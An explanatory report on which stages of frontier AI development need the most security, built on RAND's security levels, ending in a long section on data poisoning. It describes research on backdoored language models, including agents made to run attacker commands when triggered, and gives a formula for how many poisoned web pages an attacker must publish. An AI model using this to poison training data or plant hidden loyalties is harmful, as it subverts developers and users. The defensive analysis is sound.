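# Which stages of AI development need the most protection: confidentiality, integrity and availability from data collection to updates

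## The stages of AI development and the three security properties

To build a large AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, a developer collects text, images and computer code, designs a training method and runs the training in a data centre. The developer then tests the model, releases it as a service that people query over the internet, and keeps changing it after release. Each step leaves something that an attacker might want to copy, alter or switch off, and the damage differs from step to step. Someone who copies a finished model can run it almost at once, while false material added to the training data has no effect until the next training run. To decide which steps need the most protection, a developer has to ask whether a break-in at each one would speed up a rival's AI work, and whether it would let an attacker weaken the security of the AI system itself.

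### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security classifies attacks by the property they break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read an asset. Integrity means that nobody has secretly or improperly changed the asset, which could be data, code, a model or test results. Availability means that the systems used to build or run a model work when needed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) pairs each property with a threat to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. Theft of a model's weights breaks confidentiality, a hidden backdoor in the model breaks integrity, and an attack that disables an AI data centre breaks availability.

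Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers until the model's predictions closely match the desired ones. All the model's abilities are stored in the weights, so whoever holds them can run the model if they also have its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compares these with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that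 a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A late checkpoint is very nearly the finished model.

An outsider can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Companies use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but RAND also lists it as a way to steal someone else's.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch sabotage fairly easily. A mild form of subversion is a political slant, which they also think testers can find without much trouble. A backdoor is harder to catch because the model shows the hidden behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, such as a certain phrase or variable name. The most extreme form is "secret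 loyalties", where a model would work for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judge that current models are not yet capable of this.

An attacker can produce such results through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, where someone alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates the web pages or other sources that the dataset will be drawn from. Indirect poisoning doesn't require a break-in. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher, known as "Pliny the Liberator", got a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving text in public code repositories.

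Banerjee and Aarne also argue that the three properties receive very unequal attention. Companies lose revenue and customers during outages, so they have a commercial reason to protect availability. Confidentiality has had growing attention since RAND's work on weights, while integrity has had too little. Banerjee and Aarne base this argument on incentives, not measurements, and their point about availability applies better to a public service than to a research cluster, whose failures no customer sees.

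The three properties are fairly coarse for detailed analysis. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel split confidentiality into four grades: an attacker may read a whole asset, read part of it, infer something about it from its effects, or only observe that it is in use and how often. They also split integrity into four grades but leave availability undivided. The grades help with cases such as the ordinary chatbot user, who cannot read any of the model's weights but can learn a good deal about the model from its answers.

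### The six stages

Published lists divide the AI lifecycle into as few as three stages, in a draft by the US standards institute NIST (2026), and as many as 19, in *An artificial intelligence life cycle* (De Silva and Alahakoon, 2022). RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses four (design, develop, deploy, operate). A division into six separates the points at which the assets change and different people gain access to them.

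**Data collection and preparation.** The developer gathers scraped web pages, purchased collections and sometimes users' own data, and copies them into its own storage. It then cleans the data by removing duplicates, correcting labels and stripping out details such as credit card numbers. The result is a training dataset, ideally with a record of where each part came from and how it was processed. Data engineers and human labellers can change the dataset directly. Much of the data comes from the open web, so anyone who can publish a web page can add to the material the dataset draws on.

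**Research and algorithm design.** Researchers run experiments to find out which model structures, training methods and data mixtures work best. They draw on published science, computing time and their own experience, and they produce code, internal documents and algorithmic insights. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, distinguish three kinds by where they apply:

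- before and during training, as with the transformer, the architecture underlying modern language models;
- after the base model exists, as with methods of improving it from human ratings;
- when the model runs, as with ways of storing its weights in fewer digits to save memory.

Insights, as the term is used here, exclude raw datasets, model weights and knowledge that is already public. Many people tend to have access to insights, because the engineers who apply a technique have to know it, and some techniques can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and staff to use it.

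**Pre-training and post-training.** In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from the full dataset. In post-training, the developer adjusts it with smaller, more selective data so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or does a particular job well. The inputs are the dataset, the training code and large amounts of computing power, and the outputs are a series of checkpoints and the final weights. The engineers who run the jobs and the operators of the machines have access. The outside programmers who maintain shared software libraries such as PyTorch, on which most developers build, have indirect access. Google points out that large training efforts involve several runs, with staff inspecting the model and choosing new data between them, so people can intervene at many points.

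**Testing before release.** Evaluators measure how the model performs on material it has not seen, check whether it recites private data from its training, and probe it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They need the near-final model and a set of test questions. The developer uses their results to decide whether to release, restrict or retrain the model. In-house teams, paid raters and outside organisations may all take part, often with different degrees of access. Google suggests recording results in a signed statement so that a developer can later prove the tests took place.

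**Storage and serving.** The developer stores the weights on servers and loads them onto specialised chips to answer users' queries, which usually arrive through an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. The inputs are the weights and whatever users type or upload; the outputs are answers and logs. A popular service may have millions of users who can query the model, but very few employees need a complete copy of it. RAND emphasises that most uses of the weights do not require full read access, so a developer can place interfaces that resist copying between the weights and those who use them. If the developer publishes the weights, it no longer needs to protect its own copies from theft.

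**Updates and retirement.** After release, the developer monitors the model's behavior, collects complaints and ratings, trains corrected versions and eventually withdraws the old ones. The inputs are logs, feedback and incident reports, and the outputs are new weights and a growing store of old weights and data. The training staff have access again, and users can now shape the model through their ratings. A withdrawn model's weights keep all their abilities after the service closes. The lifecycle tables in RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) list decommissioning controls in both the design and operating phases, so planning for retirement begins before the model exists.

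Stages are periods of work, and several may share one building or computer cluster. An intruder who takes over a storage system may therefore reach the assets of three or four stages at once. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets by layer instead of by stage: data, software, storage, system and network.

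### How one model feeds the next

Later stages of AI development also supply data to earlier ones. In the most familiar case, people rate a model's answers and the developer turns the ratings into a dataset for later training, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google warns that someone could corrupt this feedback by deliberately rewarding wrong answers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a similar loop for monitoring, where developers use what they learn about a model in use to guide which data they collect next and how they retrain.

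Developers also use models to build new ones. Models write software and generate synthetic data that developers mix into training sets, and RAND lists research and development support among the uses of a finished model inside an organisation. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of the code he contributed in December 2025. This is weak evidence about the industry, because it is one engineer's account of his own work on an AI coding tool, but it shows how directly a deployed model can contribute to a leading AI developer's code.

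Damage usually weakens as it travels along these routes. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' analysis, which traces damage from asset to asset, an attacker who can change a training dataset at will gains only an *influence* over the resulting model, because the data affects the model only through training. Falsified test results can likewise influence the settings that a developer chooses for the next run. Because development is a loop, a late stage can also matter for its effect on future models. For example, a subverted coding assistant could plant flaws in the software that will train its replacement.

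### Attackers and security levels

How much protection a stage needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind each operation. It matches a security level (SL1 to SL5) to each class.

| Class | Typical attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
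| OC1 | Amateurs, hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
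| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while they reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they care about most. An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, has a far smaller budget than a criminal syndicate but starts with access. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

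To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes by which someone might steal weights, from deceiving an employee to armed break-in. The experts helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. A defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that route. Feasibility can differ widely between classes. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) said an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

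These scores are the experts' pooled judgements, which RAND calls rough. The experts agreed much less about the two state-level classes than about the other three. The wording of the levels reflects some of that doubt. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

A level applies to an asset and need not cover a whole company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes and a parallel set of levels. They note that a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Both sets of levels measure protection against theft. RAND's 2024 study does not cover training data poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable set of levels for integrity. A developer can use the five attacker classes to think about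 tampering at any stage, but it has no established SL3 or SL4 for measuring its protection against tampering.

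## How to decide whether a stage is security-critical

A developer with a limited security budget has to choose where to spend first. RAND's lifecycle guide sorts security controls into 15 families, such as access control, logging and supply chain security, and marks the phases in which each family belongs. Eleven belong in all four phases. The exceptions are output monitoring and secure deployment processes, which begin in the develop phase, runtime monitoring, which begins in the deploy phase, and decommissioning. RAND repeats the families because the same safeguard takes a different form in each phase and a gap in one phase can undermine the whole system. This helps a developer build a complete security programme, but it gives no reason to secure either the training cluster or the customer-facing service first.

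RAND ranks the controls within each phase by estimating which could reduce risk the most. The estimate uses a weighted sum of threats from two published catalogues, one from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and one from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), so a control that addresses many threats tends to rank higher. For models used inside a company, RAND lists regular auditing of the model's interface as addressing 19 threats and a cap on requests from any one source as addressing three.

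The ranking depends on whose threats the catalogue covers. RAND's list for training puts anonymising and minimising the data first, ahead of isolating the training environment. A hospital that trains a small model on patient records might agree with that order, but a company whose training cluster holds a nearly finished frontier model probably would not. Hodgson and colleagues wrote RAND's guide for all types of AI systems and offer the order only as a starting point.

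The threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends argues that anyone who ranks threats should specify the scheme they used. Its example is model theft, which is a priority for companies that create models but perhaps matters less than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting. The rival-gain and undermining tests form one such scheme. They reflect the concerns of developers and governments, and they leave out some serious harms. For example, the theft of users' private conversations could badly hurt those users and still pass neither test, so a developer needs other grounds for protecting the conversations, such as privacy law.

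### The procedure

The classification of a stage takes five steps.

1. List the assets present at the stage, including code, records and test results as well as data and weights.
2. For each asset, write down what an attacker would gain or break by violating its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability.
3. Apply the rival-gain test to each entry. How much time or compute would a rival save, could the rival use what it took, and how long would the advantage last?
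4. Apply the undermining test to each entry. What would inherit the damage, how hard would the damage be to detect, and could the developer undo it?
5. Weigh exposure, meaning how many people and systems can reach the asset and which classes of attacker are likely to try.

A stage is security-critical if at least one entry passes either test to a serious degree. For example, the code that decides which scraped web pages enter a training dataset produces three entries. A thief who reads the code learns how the developer cleans its data, which may save a rival some work. Someone who alters it can let chosen pages through, and the model will learn from them. Someone who disables it holds up data collection until an engineer restores it. Only the entry for altering the code looks serious at first sight.

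Exposure comes last because a stage may have low exposure when the developer already guards it well. If low exposure counted against calling the stage critical, the developer could conclude that the guards were unnecessary and remove them. It is safer to use the two tests to decide whether a stage is critical, and exposure to decide how much protection it needs and how soon.

The stage most exposed to attack may also differ from the stage where an attack would do the most damage. In RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, weaknesses in training data carry the greatest overall risk, while the interfaces through which people use a model are major points of exposure. Anyone with an account can attack an interface, but the effects of a poisoned dataset can last for the life of the model.

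### Putting numbers on a rival's gain

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, so a rival that steals a method can train as if it had more computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by the research organisation Epoch AI, defines effective compute as a developer's training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, insights that save a rival *t* months multiply its effective compute by 2^(*t*/*h*).

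The usual value for *h* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on two standard collections of text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, 12 months of stolen insights have the same effect as multiplying a rival's compute by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A rival with $100 million to spend on computing could train a model that would otherwise have cost about $280 million.

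The theft saves the rival the full 12 months only if it would have needed that long to reach the same insights on its own. If published papers and its own research would have led it there in four months, the theft saves only four months, and the gain falls to 2^0.5, or about 1.4 times. But a training run that starts during those four months still gets the whole 2.8-fold boost, so the lower figure understates the benefit to a rival about to begin a large run.

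Four months is a realistic figure for the leading companies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At that pace, a model takes a little over four months to gain 0.2 units. Closing a gap in overall capability may take a different amount of time from rediscovering a particular technique, but scores this close suggest that a year's exclusive advantage is unusual among these companies.

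The same work gives a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues modelled a system's capability *C* as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from families of models whose members shared a training recipe, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year. On this estimate, 12 months of insights multiply a rival's effective compute by about six, and four months by about 1.8.

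That estimate is very uncertain. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to measure *k*. The estimated compute requirement falls four- or fivefold a year for the first two and twentyfold for the third. Across the three, the range is 1 to 50. At 1, stolen insights save no compute, while at 50, 12 months are worth 50 times the compute and four months about 3.7 times. When the researchers looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central figure was 9 and the range was 3 to 40.

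The eight-month figure is also uncertain. An early version of the 2024 study gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which would make stealing 12 months of progress equivalent to having 1.8 to 5.3 times the compute. The published version, by Ho and colleagues, gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which widens that range to about 1.5 to 64 times.

Other estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's article offers a guess that the compute requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and estimates that it halves every two months.

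| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain if theft saves 12 months | Gain if theft saves 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 6 times | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10-fold | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 60 times | 3.9 times |

The central estimates differ by a factor of less than three for a theft that saves the thief four months, but by a factor of about 21 for one that saves a year. So a developer with close rivals can be fairly confident that a typical theft of insights would give those rivals a moderate gain in compute, but a developer worried about a rival that is years behind can't usefully estimate the gain.

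The disagreement also affects the threshold a developer sets for a "serious" gain. If the threshold is a doubling of effective compute, reaching it takes eight months of insights on the first estimate in the table, under five on the second and two on the last. If the developer instead sets the threshold in months of lead, before anyone looks at the individual stages, it doesn't have to pick an estimate first.

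### What the average rate leaves out

Progress is less even than a steady monthly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A thief might therefore gain very little from 12 months of research in a quiet period, but more from one major technique than from several years of average progress. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were roughly ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, that gain equals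 about 27 months of ordinary progress.

The same experiments suggest that a small rival gains less. At about 10^15 operations of training compute, a tiny amount by current standards, all the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times over the older network. The gain grew with scale, and Epoch AI reports that simply extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives more than 20,000 times. The largest experiment used about 10^18 operations, so the last five orders of magnitude are untested, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A thief who can afford only small training runs may get little from a method designed for very large ones.

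The calculation also can't separate the gain that comes from better training methods from the gain that comes from better data. Epoch AI's article suggests that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, including text that other models generated. If so, a rival that steals a training method but not the dataset gets only part of the benefit, and some of the weight that the calculation seems to give to research should go to data collection.

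The formula doesn't apply directly to weights, because a rival that steals them skips the training run. It saves what it would have spent to train an equal model, and that amount shrinks as methods improve. A year after a model is trained with $200 million of compute, matching it costs about $33 million if the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, or about $71 million if it halves every eight months. Stolen insights also lose value when others discover or publish them, a property that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life.

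### How far the damage spreads

To apply the undermining test, a developer first traces what depends on the asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish four grades of integrity attack that are useful here. An attacker may be able to change an asset at will, change part of it, influence it through something it depends on, or contribute to it, which means adding material without being able to read what is already there. They consider the ability to contribute unusually damaging in AI because some poisoning attacks require nothing more. It is also the easiest ability to get, since publishing a web page can be enough.

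Some changes last because the system saves them, and others vanish when a process ends. Training software often alters samples slightly as it loads them, to add variety, and doesn't write the altered versions back to storage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with this step leaves the stored dataset untouched. The model still learns from the tampered samples, so the damage passes into the weights even though an inspection of the dataset finds nothing wrong. Serving software, by contrast, normally reads the weights without saving a new version, so an intruder there may corrupt many answers without permanently changing the model.

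Detection depends on when the attacker acted. For the design phase, RAND recommends checking datasets and model code with hashes and digital signatures. If anyone changes a file after the developer has signed it, the signature no longer matches. A signature does not protect against a web page that was poisoned before the developer collected it. For training, RAND suggests monitoring the model's error rate for unusual changes. This may well reveal crude poisoning, but a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase can leave the average error almost unchanged.

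Damage can be easy or nearly impossible to undo. An engineer can restore altered filtering code from a backup in minutes. But if a model has already learned from pages that the altered code let in, the developer may have to find and remove them, then train again at close to the cost of the original run. If the flawed model has also generated training data for a successor, or customers have downloaded copies of it, retraining the original doesn't fix everything that inherited the flaw. The undermining test therefore gives the most weight to damage that enters early and goes unnoticed until late. This is consistent with RAND's finding that weaknesses in training data spread to every deployment of the model.

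### When a theft prepares an attack, and when an attack only causes delay

The two tests are easy to apply when theft helps a rival and tampering weakens the system, but two kinds of compromise do not fit that division.

In the first case, a loss of secrecy makes later tampering easier. Someone who steals the code that filters web pages can learn which pages it rejects and write poisoned pages that it accepts, even though the theft itself changes nothing and may be of little use to a rival. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' terms, an attacker who could previously only contribute can now also read the rules that contributions have to pass. They describe a similar danger with test results, which show an attacker where a model fails. A developer should therefore apply the undermining test to breaches of confidentiality as well as integrity.

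Nearly any internal document helps an attacker a little, so it is reasonable to count a theft as undermining only when it removes an obstacle that the attacker would otherwise have struggled to get past. Stealing the filter adds less if the attacker could learn what it accepts by publishing a few hundred test pages and seeing which of them a model later repeats. It also matters how quickly the developer notices the theft, because replacing the filter makes the stolen copy much less useful. However, any poisoned pages collected in the meantime stay in the dataset until someone removes them.

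The second case is sabotage that helps a rival only by slowing the leader. Suppose an attacker destroys equipment and delays the leading developer by two months. The rival gets no new method, data or model, and its own work goes no faster, so under a strict reading the attack fails the rival-gain test. Yet if the rival was four months behind, the attack has halved the lead. The 2025 benchmark comparison suggests that the top companies are close together, so even a modest delay could change which of them is ahead.

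The strict reading is still the better rule for most developers. If every delay counted as a rival's gain, every stage would be critical, because a power failure can delay any of them. A delay may not even help the rival. A rival that trains its models on the leader's outputs, or copies the leader's published research, has less to copy while the leader is delayed. The exception is a developer, or a government behind it, whose main aim is to keep a lead over a particular rival. It should record delays separately and compare each with the length of the lead, since losing two months matters much more to a developer that is four months ahead than to one that is three years ahead. Sabotage that does more than cause delay, such as disabling the systems that detect intruders, meets the undermining test whether or not it helps a rival.

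### Whether to classify assets instead of stages

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue for organising the whole analysis around assets. A security team goes through the weaknesses it knows about and records what each would let an attacker do to any of eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, the criteria for testing and monitoring, and the results of that testing and monitoring. The team then looks up which attacks those abilities make possible, and it can reuse the record when researchers publish a new attack. In the approach that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues criticise, the team starts from a known attack, such as data poisoning, and looks for ways to carry it out against its product, which it has to do again for every new attack.

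There are good reasons to analyze security by asset rather than by stage. Attackers want weights or data, whatever stage the developer thinks it is in. Training and analysis alternate many times before a model is ready, so the boundaries between stages are unclear. Many companies also skip most stages because they buy a trained model and build on it. An asset-based analysis lets such a company state its assumptions about the security of a model whose training it never saw.

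But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also show why the stage still matters, by comparing what an attacker could do to the same asset at different points. During collection, a training dataset is fully readable and writable. During training, the software only needs to read it. At deployment the dataset is absent, but the model has memorised parts of it, and a persistent user may be able to extract some of them. Model parameters don't exist during collection. The training software must be able to write to them, while the serving software only reads them. Simply labelling the dataset "critical" would hide these differences, which determine the defence a developer needs at each point.

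Stages also correspond to things a developer can manage, such as teams, buildings and budgets. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that lifecycle approaches give a holistic view of security work and encourage developers to build security in early, while threat-based approaches give a better understanding of attackers' motives and methods. The five-step procedure borrows from the asset-based method, because it starts with a list of assets and tests each one at every stage where it appears. Each stage then gets the rating of its most serious entry.

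Confidentiality also needs a check across stages, because a copy of the final weights is worth the same to a thief whether it comes from the training cluster, an outside tester's machine or an archive of retired models. The weights are only as secure as the least protected place that holds them. Integrity is different, because altering an archived copy does no harm unless someone puts that copy back into use.

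## Collecting and preparing training data

An outsider can poison training data without a break-in by tampering with large public sources such as Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

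Integrity is the main concern at this stage. A rival gains little by stealing a developer's collection of public web pages, because it can collect the same pages itself. A developer that loses its copy can usually collect most of them again. But once a model has learned from poisoned pages, removing the effect may require another training run. Confidentiality matters more for the private parts of a dataset, such as tasks that a developer has paid experts to write.

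### From a web page to a model

A poisoned document can fail at several points before it affects a model. The developer's crawler, the program that copies web pages, has to find it before collection ends. The developer may then discard it when removing duplicates, spam and low-quality text. The remaining pool may be larger than the developer needs, so the developer may also leave the document out when choosing how much web text, code and reference material to use. Even a document that reaches training may have no lasting effect, because the training data contains too few others like it or because later training on clean data weakens what the model learned from it.

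Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker can't control what survives filtering, what the developer selects or how it changes the model. The attacker can compensate by publishing more. To get *n* documents into the final dataset, an attacker must publish about

*N* = *n* / (*c* × *f* × *s*)

documents, where *c* is the share that the crawler collects, *f* is the share of those that pass the filters, and *s* is the share of the remainder that the developer selects. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents, the crawler finds half of what the attacker publishes, one in 100 passes the filters and the developer selects one in ten. The attacker must then publish 500,000 documents. If the attacker has stolen the filtering rules and can write documents that always pass, 5,000 are enough.

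These rates are invented, and real losses are less regular. Filters tend to keep or remove similar documents together, so one rule might remove all of an attacker's documents or none. The formula still helps show which defences matter. A filter that stops 99 percent of poisoned documents forces the attacker to produce 100 times as many, but the attack is still possible if only a small number need to get through.

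### How many poisoned documents are enough

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison, because the attacker would have to control 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

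The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a given amount of computing power, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

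The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. Models of every size showed rises above 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

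The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the data was very different for the smallest and largest models:

| Model size | Training data | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in about 28,600 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016%, or one token in about 619,000 |

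The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents worked equally well. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The Wikipedia estimate of 0.27 percent is nearly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

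The study leaves out much of what a real attacker would face. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to get past a crawler or filter. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives post-training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

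### Larger models and more complex behaviour

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether larger models are easier to poison. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the evidence as limited and somewhat conflicting. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues then tested 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025). They gave each model further training (fine-tuning) on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were harmful.

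Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for answering dangerous requests and for adopting a political bias. For a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code, the trend was in the same direction but not significant (*p* = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In Google's Gemma-2 family, however, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues note that realistic poisoning rates could be orders of magnitude below their minimum of 0.5 percent. Their experiments also began with finished models, so they support a link between size and susceptibility but do not show how it works in pre-training.

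*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and in the main experiments they poisoned 0.1 percent of those tokens. They then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

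The backdoor survived all the post-training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear on a target's computers, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9 and 13.1 percent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the largest model did so on only 10.5 percent. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower, but a widely used agent would give an attacker many attempts.

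Ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor. After pre-training, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on general benchmarks, and they issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples without the trigger. The clean models never issued it.

These results fill two gaps that Souly and colleagues left, since they involve a harmful action and full post-training. But they don't show that a few hundred documents are enough for a reliable attack of this kind. The 92.7 percent figure comes from 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. All three models trained on the same amount of text, whereas a developer would normally use more text for a larger model.

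More complex behaviour may need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden actions by agents, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor reached 90 percent success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Adding clean data didn't protect the model, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Because fine-tuning differs from pre-training, 1,000 can't be used as a threshold for web poisoning, but the result is a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every behaviour.

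Sabotage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far poisoned data worsens a model's general command of language. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one of each pair had poisoned data, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

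where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* is 1, for example, spreading the same poisoned text through a dataset 20 times as large cuts the damage to about a twentieth. An outsider who wants to make a large model worse at everything must therefore contaminate a substantial share of its data, while an outsider who wants to plant a narrow backdoor may not need to.

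None of these experiments tried to create a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoning pre-training data could create one, because that may require more precise changes than an attacker can make through documents scattered across the web. The strongest evidence for this route therefore concerns triggered backdoors in small models.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

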